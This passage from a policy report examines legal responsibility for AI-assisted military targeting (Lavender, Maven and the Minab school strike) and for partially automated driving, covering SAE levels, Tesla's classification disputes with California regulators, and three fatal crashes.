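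The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but less over how officers behaved. Officers under pressure could spend 20 seconds on each name even if an army directive required independent examination. Outsiders cannot tell how common such brief checks were, what the army counted as an error, or which strikes began with a Lavender entry. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that nobody could fully assess the claims unless the military opened its systems to inspection. Neither side disputes that a person approved the attacks, so Lavender falls outside the definitions of an autonomous weapon on either account.

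### Maven in the war with Iran

The main American targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military staff use this single program to plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and can finish in minutes what used to take hours or days. The system also takes in some information from large language models such as Claude.

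The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

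A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer to review each one because many teams work at once and planners prepare some targets long in advance. The US military has not published how many of the targets Maven proposed or how long anyone spent reviewing them.

A congressional hearing on 16 September examined the problem of speed. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentioned decision-support systems as well as autonomous targeting. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control, because AI recommendations leave less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, later told O'Connor that operators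 have so little time to review target files that mistakes are bound to happen. The five witnesses came from advocacy groups, think tanks and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or Palantir, which are better placed to know how long reviews take.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

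Accounts of the software's role differ. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people and old data, not AI. Bloomberg later interviewed people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven listed the site among its recommended targets. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to the same summary. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

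*Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), an article in the Ukrainian outlet Focus, reports more of Bloomberg's findings. For almost ten years, satellite images had shown new walls and entrances separating the school from the military compound. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the target-planning database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

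CNN's sources gave a different account, reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If staff dismissed the alerts, they knew they were taking a risk, which is much closer to the state of mind a criminal court would look for than a mistaken assumption that the software had checked the data.

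### Who might have to answer

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical commander who, at 02:47, receives a target recommended by an ally's software with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. In the article the strike goes well. Suppose instead that the target turns out to be a clinic full of patients.

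To convict the approving officer of a war crime, prosecutors would normally have to prove that the officer knew the building was civilian. International courts have sometimes accepted recklessness, meaning that the person saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway. An honest but careless mistake is not enough. The defence could use the score of 0.94 to show that the officer believed the target was lawful, and the prosecution could use it to show that the officer knew of a 6 percent chance that it was not. Both arguments are weak unless someone has tested whether targets with that score are correct 94 percent of the time.

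A charge of dereliction of duty is easier to prove because negligence can suffice. Prosecutors would still have to show which checks the officer was obliged to make. An officer who took only a quick look would have met that obligation if the army required nothing more.

Senior commanders have more control over the process, since they decide how many targets to strike in a day and how many people review them. Command responsibility fits this case better than it fits the drone swarm, because a subordinate chose the target. But if that officer made an honest mistake, the superior had no crime to prevent or punish.

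Prosecutors could instead charge the superior directly, as the person who ordered attacks through a process known to be unreliable. An officer looking at one name from a list with a 10 percent error rate does not know whether that name is wrong, but a general who orders a thousand approvals from the list, with no effective check, can expect about a hundred mistakes. The general could answer that every method of choosing targets produces errors and that no treaty sets an acceptable rate. It is unsettled whether accepting a known error rate counts as recklessness towards the people in a particular building.

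A claim against the state avoids these problems of individual guilt and could rest on a failure to take feasible precautions. But it is hard to find a court that can hear the case and a government willing to bring it. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. They settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

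The developer is the hardest to hold responsible. A company employee could be an accomplice to a war crime, but only if they knew of the crime and, under some legal tests, intended to help it. American courts have rejected civil claims against manufacturers over combat, as they did in the *Vincennes* case, and they also protect contractors who built equipment to detailed government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew of. Palantir's reply over Minab suggests another dispute, over what the product was supposed to do. A failure to flag old data is a defect if the company promised that function, but if staff only assumed it existed, whoever trained them is at fault.

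### Why a short approval is poor evidence of fault

After a wrongful strike, investigators can often identify who approved it. General David Petraeus, a retired commander of American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, said of Minab in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, a particular person made a decision that killed children, which is enough for the public to blame that person. Elish's moral crumple zone describes this situation.

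To prove fault, the prosecution needs much more than a log. The log may show that an officer spent 20 seconds on a file, but the prosecution also has to show what a longer review would have found. Semafor's reporting on Minab illustrates the problem. Reviewers who had only the outdated information, and did not compare current satellite photographs with older ones, would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Ten more minutes with the same file might have changed nothing. It is then more useful to ask why the file was wrong and who could have corrected it, and the answer involves analysts, database managers and officials who cut staff. Калинин reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team had checked the site.

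Sometimes the records do not even show whether software was involved. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press.

Ray Ramos, a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, describes a case that did not involve AI in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. A court deciding whether he had been negligent would still have had to ask what a reasonable officer would have done with the same reports. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him,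 though he opposes letting machines make the decision.

### Does the law of war close the gap?

Defenders of the existing definitions can reply that the software's label does not matter. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and do everything feasible to verify a target. Armed forces describe the human role in different words, but The Cove points out that the test of what a reasonable commander would do still applies.

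The Minab strike supports part of this reply. The school was a fixed building, and images had shown for years that it was separate from the base, so the attackers could hardly argue that they had no time to check. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, a conclusion that does not depend on what Maven did. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That standard of proof is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, which would also require a defendant.

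The reply is weaker for individuals. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Military investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of war. Sixteen people faced disciplinary measures but no criminal charges, because the investigators concluded that nobody had known the building was a hospital. Software that supplies a plausible reason for each target could make a defence of not knowing available more often.

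The standard itself is also a problem, because feasibility depends on the time and staff available, which commanders partly control. If armies everywhere adopt ninety-second approvals, these may come to look like what a reasonable commander does. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that decision-support systems can weaken the human judgement on which compliance with the law depends.

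The duties therefore exist without a special definition, but victims and prosecutors still lack the evidence to enforce them against individuals. The Cove proposes procedures that would supply some of that evidence, such as recording which model made a recommendation, its confidence score and where its data came from, and requiring a second person to approve the riskier strikes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces do not get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

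Congress could also change how Directive 3000.09 defines its scope. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported. Software like Maven could then need testing and approval before use, even though a person approves each target. Central Command has tightened its procedures since Minab and now uses more AI to verify its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI checks may catch another outdated record, but they also give the approving officer more machine output to trust.

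## Driving automation levels and Tesla's choice of Level 2

California and other American states regulate self-driving cars using categories that engineers devised as a common vocabulary. SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, first issued its J3016 standard in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving features into six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). A feature's level depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, as does a weapon's classification under the Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous.

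### How SAE sorts driving features

The standard starts from the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of driving, which includes steering, braking, accelerating, signalling, planning manoeuvres, and watching and responding to the road. It excludes choosing a destination and route, so a person who only types in an address is not driving. Meg Jones's lift example showed how much can depend on where a drafter draws that boundary.

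When a feature breaks down or reaches the limits of its design, someone or something has to take over the driving or bring the car to a stable stop. SAE calls this the fallback. The limits, which it calls the operational design domain, can include road types, speeds, weather, times of day and a mapped area.

Five questions then place a feature at a level:

1. Does it steer the car or control its speed for a sustained period?
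2. Does it do both at once?
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Can it drive wherever a competent human could, without special limits?

The first question separates Level 0 from Level 1, the second separates Level 1 from Level 2, and so on up to Level 5. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment.

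| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Driver |
| 1 | Shared | Person | Person | Driver |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Person | "Fallback-ready user" |
| 4 | System, within limits | System | System | Passenger |
| 5 | System, without special limits | System | System | Passenger |

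The levels apply to features, so one car can have a Level 2 motorway feature and a Level 4 parking feature. A higher level does not mean a more sophisticated system. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

### Who watches the road

A Level 2 feature may steer, brake and accelerate for a whole journey, but it detects only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to notice the rest and act at once. At Level 3 the system monitors the road by itself, so the driver may look away. They must still respond if the car alerts them to take over or something obviously breaks, and the car must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert.

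Two cars with the same cameras and software could be classified at different levels, and this could change who is blamed if the car fails to brake for a child who runs into the road. A Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road and can be accused of carelessness for missing the child. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so the system is the obvious thing to blame unless it had prompted the driver to take over.

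The levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, whether or not the person performs it. A Level 1 driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user. SAE has a sensible reason for this, since a feature would otherwise change level whenever someone misused it. But this also means a feature can qualify as Level 2 by assuming an attentive driver, without evidence that drivers actually pay attention.

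SAE also doesn't count a brief lapse by a Level 1 or 2 feature as a system failure if the lapse comes from an inherent limit of the feature's design. For example, if a Level 2 feature was never designed to recognise a parked fire engine and drives into one, the system has not failed in SAE's sense. Elish objected to the same reasoning about the autopilot on Flight 447.

### The manufacturer assigns the level

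SAE considers it impossible to specify a set of tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer therefore assigns the level, which expresses its "design intent". The manufacturer is also expected to explain the feature's limits to users, for example in the owner's manual.

A company developing a Level 4 feature usually puts a test driver in the car to supervise it. SAE states that the feature remains Level 4, because the test driver is there only until the design is finished. This is important for Tesla because a supervised car may have either a Level 2 feature or an unfinished Level 4 one, and an observer at the roadside cannot tell which.

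This is a reasonable way for engineers to agree on terms. SAE calls its levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal", and a level does not certify that a feature is safe. But SAE also says that one purpose of the standard is to answer questions of scope in laws and regulations, and lawmakers have used it that way.

### From vocabulary to legal threshold

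The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. California made the levels part of the test for whether a company needs a permit.

California's statute defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without physical control or monitoring by a human operator. The older version, which LegiScan reproduces, did not mention SAE and excluded driver-assistance systems that needed such control or monitoring to drive. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made the link to the SAE levels in its *Adopted Regulatory Text* (2020), which defined an autonomous test vehicle as one capable of operating at Levels 3, 4 or 5. The California Legislature later added the same three levels to the statute.

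California combined a statute based on what the technology can do with SAE's levels, which are based on what the manufacturer intends. This gave manufacturers considerable influence over whether the state's permit rules applied to their own products.

In 2023, Mercedes-Benz obtained a permit from California to sell a Level 3 feature that drove on certain motorways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. By then, Tesla's system could attempt whole journeys through cities, but it needed no such permit because Tesla required the driver to keep watching.

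### Tesla's letters to the regulator

In October 2020 Tesla released "Autosteer on City Streets", which it also called "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), to a limited group of employees and customers. According to a letter from the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2021), the system could drive to a chosen destination, respond to stop signs and traffic lights, and turn at junctions.

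The DMV had been asking Tesla about its technology since late 2019 and reminding the company that it had no permit to deploy autonomous vehicles, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In November 2020 Tesla replied with a list of things the software could not recognise or respond to, including stationary objects, road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads.

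Tesla used the list to argue that Full Self-Driving belongs at Level 2, because a feature that cannot respond to a fire engine needs a driver who can. The list might also look like an embarrassing admission about a product sold under that name. In a later lawsuit, it could help an injured person show that Tesla knew of the hazard.

Miguel Acosta, who ran the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, then asked which of these limitations would remain in the final public release, according to EV Pulse. Tesla's lawyer Eric Williams replied in December that the company expected the feature to stay largely unchanged and at Level 2, Electrek reported. Williams also wrote that "neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system", according to Carscoops. Autopilot was Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance package.

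Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was meanwhile predicting Level 5 by the end of 2021. The California DMV raised this in a call on 9 March 2021. According to notes the DMV released after a public-records request (California DMV, 2021), Tesla engineer CJ Moore answered that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality". Tesla's representatives told the DMV that the feature was "firmly in L2".

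They also proposed measuring progress by how often drivers had to intervene, which would have to fall to about once every one or two million miles before the system could move to a higher level. SAE has no such threshold. Its levels depend on what a feature is designed to do, so a Level 4 prototype could need help every hundred miles, while a feature that needed help every million miles would still be Level 2 if Tesla designed it for a supervising driver. Tesla was using evidence about performance to defend a classification based on intent, and the DMV had no independent measurement of either.

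### What Level 2 spared the company

Acosta's follow-up letter recorded that Tesla would seek the appropriate permits if it developed Level 3 features or higher. Under the rules of the time, a manufacturer that tested an autonomous vehicle on public roads had to:

- obtain a testing permit and identify each vehicle;
- show that it could pay $5 million in damages for injury, death or property damage;
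- use test drivers whom it had trained and authorised, and who were its employees, contractors or other designated people;
- report any collision to the DMV within ten days;
- file a yearly report of each "disengagement", when the driver took over or the system gave up control for safety reasons.

It needed a separate permit before the public could use the technology outside a test.

Tesla held a testing permit but reported no autonomous testing on California's public roads in 2020, as CarBuzz noted. By March 2021, its City Streets pilot had 824 cars in 37 states and had covered more than 153,000 miles. Most of the participants were in California, and 71 were not employees. Tesla was already recording when the feature failed or switched off, and Moore described these events to the DMV as "disengagements". Tesla therefore had the information that permit holders were required to file, but the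 rules did not require the company to disclose it for a Level 2 feature.

### The marketing case

The DMV accepted for licensing purposes that Tesla's cars were not autonomous, but in November 2023 it filed accusations that the company had advertised them as though they were. Tesla's website had described a system able to complete trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025.

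On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. According to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension by changing how it used "Autopilot".

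Tesla complied. It had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (FSD), and the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced in February that the company would keep both licences. Although the case was about drivers overestimating their cars, Tesla's changes gave more of them a reason to buy the more capable system. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla had also withdrawn Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, which steered owners towards a $99-a-month FSD subscription.

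Tesla nevertheless sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Buyers who want their money back had a separate setback in October 2026, when a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Californian customers to sue as a class over Tesla's self-driving claims, as reported in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Losing class status does not settle whether the claims were misleading, but few people will sue a carmaker on their own over the price of a software package.

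The state's case changed the product's name but not its classification, so Tesla did not need a new permit from the DMV or have to file new crash reports with it. The clearer name may even help Tesla in court, because a driver who bought a product labelled "supervised" will find it harder to claim they didn't know they had to supervise it.

### Supervised cars and driverless taxis

Tesla still sells the supervised system in the United States as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after German criticism of the old name, as Lambert reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

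Tesla also runs a small driverless taxi service within mapped areas. It now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only to owners who add their cars to the taxi fleet, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*.

Once Tesla offers rides without a driver, regulators can decide how many cars it may use. The company asked Nevada for permission to operate up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas, but the state allowed ten, limited them to 45 miles per hour and banned airport pickups (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). Nevada sets no comparable limit on how many residents may buy the supervised system. This difference is justified if drivers supervise well, because each car then has a human to catch its mistakes. Otherwise, the state is tightly controlling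 ten cars while allowing many more similar ones on the road without such a limit.

### The last 30 seconds before a crash

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if an automated system of Level 2 or higher was active at any time within 30 seconds of the impact. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers more than half a mile in that time. The agency relaxed some reporting requirements in 2025 but kept the 30-second rule.

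The rule addresses a problem that NHTSA documented a year later. In sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, the agency found that Autopilot stopped controlling the car, on average, less than one second before the first impact. An order covering only systems active at the moment of impact would have let companies omit such crashes from their reports.

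The finding does not establish that Tesla programmed Autopilot to switch off so that the driver would get the blame, although some critics took it as evidence of this. Software may disengage when it encounters something it cannot handle, which can happen just as a crash becomes unavoidable. Tesla's own published statistics also counted a crash against Autopilot if the system had been active within five seconds of impact. More importantly, a handover of less than a second is compatible with Level 2. The driver is supposed to have been watching all along, so the car does not have to give the warning period that SAE expects at Level 3.

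NHTSA's order only determines what companies must report. It does not make them liable, and a report does not show that the software caused the crash. Comparisons between brands are also unreliable, because a manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Still, the order shows that a regulator can define a rule's scope so that it covers crashes even when the software hands control to the driver at the last second. California already used the same 30-second interval for autonomous vehicles, whose recorders must preserve sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*.

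### Judging a feature by its use

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, want regulators to judge a driving feature by how it is used on public roads, regardless of the automation level its maker declares. In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), they asked whether Tesla was in effect testing an automated driving system using its customers as test drivers.

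SAE's rule about test drivers supports their suspicion. If Tesla's real goal was a car that needed no driver, then the customer was supervising an unfinished Level 4 or 5 system, and the feature had never been Level 2. But Tesla's lawyer, Williams, wrote in a letter that the final version of City Streets would still need a supervising driver. A regulator applying the design-intent test therefore has to decide whether Williams or Musk spoke for the company. That question would be less important under a test based on use.

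It would also end the odd situation in which a car with a less experienced supervisor is regulated more lightly. Suppose two identical cars run the same software on the same street. One belongs to a company that admits it is developing a driverless car, so the company must have a trained employee at the wheel, carry $5 million of insurance and report collisions to the state. The other has an ordinary customer at the wheel and faces none of these requirements, because its maker calls the feature Level 2.

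The objection to a use test is that a manufacturer needs to know which rules apply before it sells a car. A few drivers falling asleep with cruise control on should not make it an autonomous system. Regulators could reduce this problem by looking at the use a company designs for and encourages, such as complete journeys through city traffic, and ignoring isolated misuse. They would still have to decide which of the many Level 2 systems that other carmakers sell count as autonomous.

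Tesla also argues more broadly that a supervising driver is a real safeguard, and some evidence supports this. Tesla phoned each of the first pilot participants to explain the feature's limits, and planned to screen later ones using data about their driving. Its cars warn drivers who seem inattentive. Tesla also reports fewer crashes per mile with its supervised system than for American drivers in general, although newer cars and different roads could account for part of the gap. These figures cover the software and the driver together, so they don't measure how the software would perform alone.

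NHTSA's investigation of the sixteen crashes shows how driver supervision can fail. In the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, though the cars had detected hands on the wheel. Most of these drivers had apparently satisfied Tesla's attention checks. These findings show that hands on the wheel are weak evidence of attention. They don't show how often supervision works, because the investigation left out the times a driver prevented a crash.

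The problem may get worse as the software improves. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take 83 years to cover a million miles, the lower of the two figures Tesla gave the DMV. Well before a system became that reliable, it might need help once in 12,000 miles. Its driver would have to pay constant attention through a year of driving to be ready for the one time it needed help, and automation bias makes that hard.

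In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), Widen and Koopman propose rules for negligence claims when a human and a computer share the driving. They would treat the software as a "computer driver" that can be negligent, hold the manufacturer responsible for that negligence, and limit when the manufacturer can shift blame to the human. American courts have so far had to divide responsibility case by case after fatal crashes, while Britain and Germany have passed statutes on it.

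California has moved partway towards their view of classification. Rules the state approved in April 2026 cover a vehicle "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5. Under the rules, published in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the presence of a person monitoring a car does not affect whether it is an autonomous test vehicle. To classify a car, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media. It could therefore treat a chief executive's public promises as evidence against the claims in a lawyer's letter.

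The rules also increase the burden on manufacturers whose systems legally count as autonomous. A manufacturer must now submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. For ordinary cars, it must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

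The new definition may or may not cover Tesla's supervised system. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) presented capability and design goal as alternatives, but the final definition also requires the vehicle to be capable of driving without a human monitor. Tesla could rely on that requirement, and on the DMV's statement in February 2026 that cars with the features in the marketing case "cannot now" operate as autonomous vehicles.

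If the system were reclassified, Tesla would need a deployment permit for its customers to keep using it. A testing permit would not cover them, because the rules define testing as driving by a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees. Until Tesla got a deployment permit, the DMV would have to stop Californians from using a feature they had already paid for.

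## Three fatal crashes and who was held responsible

Regulators classify a driving system before any crash, but its SAE level does not bind the prosecutors and juries who decide who is responsible for a death. Three fatal American crashes in 2018 and 2019 led to the convictions of two people who had been in the driver's seat and to a large verdict against a carmaker.

### Tempe, 2018: a test car with a safety operator

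On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

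The software had been driving for 19 minutes when the car's radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a marked crossing, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different moments. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

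The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid violent stops after false alarms, and it gave the operator no alert during that second. When the delay ended, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not have prevented the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

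The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road with her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the centre console about a third of the time, and she looked up one second before impact. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, according to Newsday (2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react.

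The NTSB described Uber's system as intended to be Level 4, though it was unfinished and needed supervision. Arizona's requirements depended instead on whether someone was in the car. An executive order issued seventeen days before the crash required a company testing an empty car to send the state a written statement that, among other things, the car could reach a safe condition if its system failed. A company with a person in the car did not have to send this statement, and Uber did not send one.

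The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seldom fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched footage from the camera facing the operator. When they did, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber had good reason to expect that others would do the same. The board listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight as further factors.

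These findings are not a legal judgment. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

Tempe is in Maricopa County, which had taken part in a safety campaign with Uber, so prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County considered whether to charge the company. In March 2019 they announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that they did not explain why. The NTSB published its criticisms of Uber eight months after the announcement.

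Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Both statements can be true. Vasquez took the blame much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone, but she probably could have prevented this death by watching the road.

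No civil jury considered Uber's role either. The company settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days and so avoided the risk of a precedent on liability, as Fortune (2018) pointed out.

### Gardena, 2019: a driver using Autopilot

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light and hit another car, killing the two people inside. Autopilot was on, according to Fortune (2023). *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*, from The Truth About Cars, reports that a Tesla engineer later testified that nobody had applied the brakes.

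Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, was supposed to watch the road and stop at the light. He worked for a limousine service and, unlike Vasquez, was not a test operator the developer had trained to supervise its software.

Los Angeles prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system, according to Krisher and Dazio (2022). He pleaded no contest to manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 a judge gave him two years' probation with 90 days of house arrest, community service and a "hospital and morgue program", according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists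 avoids jail*. He also had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

The restitution came in December 2023. That same month, after a two-year federal investigation, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to fix the system that checks whether drivers using Autopilot are paying attention. The recall shows that the weakness extended well beyond one driver, though it does not establish that a better check would have prevented the Gardena crash.

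A victim's spouse blamed both Aziz Riad and Tesla, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023). The criminal court could not divide responsibility between them because it had to decide whether the defendant was guilty. Another party's carelessness does not usually excuse a defendant whose own gross negligence helped cause a death, though a judge may consider that carelessness in sentencing. Because Vasquez and Aziz Riad both entered pleas, no jury decided whether the automation had changed what a reasonable person in their seat would have done.

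### Key Largo, 2019: Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

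As in Gardena, the system was Level 2 and the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame and that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee had settled with them separately, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial. Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. That driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot.

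Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim, which alleged that this particular car departed from its design. She allowed the design defect claim, which could succeed even if the car worked as Tesla intended. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, says the design issues at trial included whether drivers could turn Autopilot on in unsafe conditions and whether it monitored their attention adequately. The jury also considered whether Tesla's public statements had suggested abilities that the system lacked. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

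In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### From $329 million to $243 million

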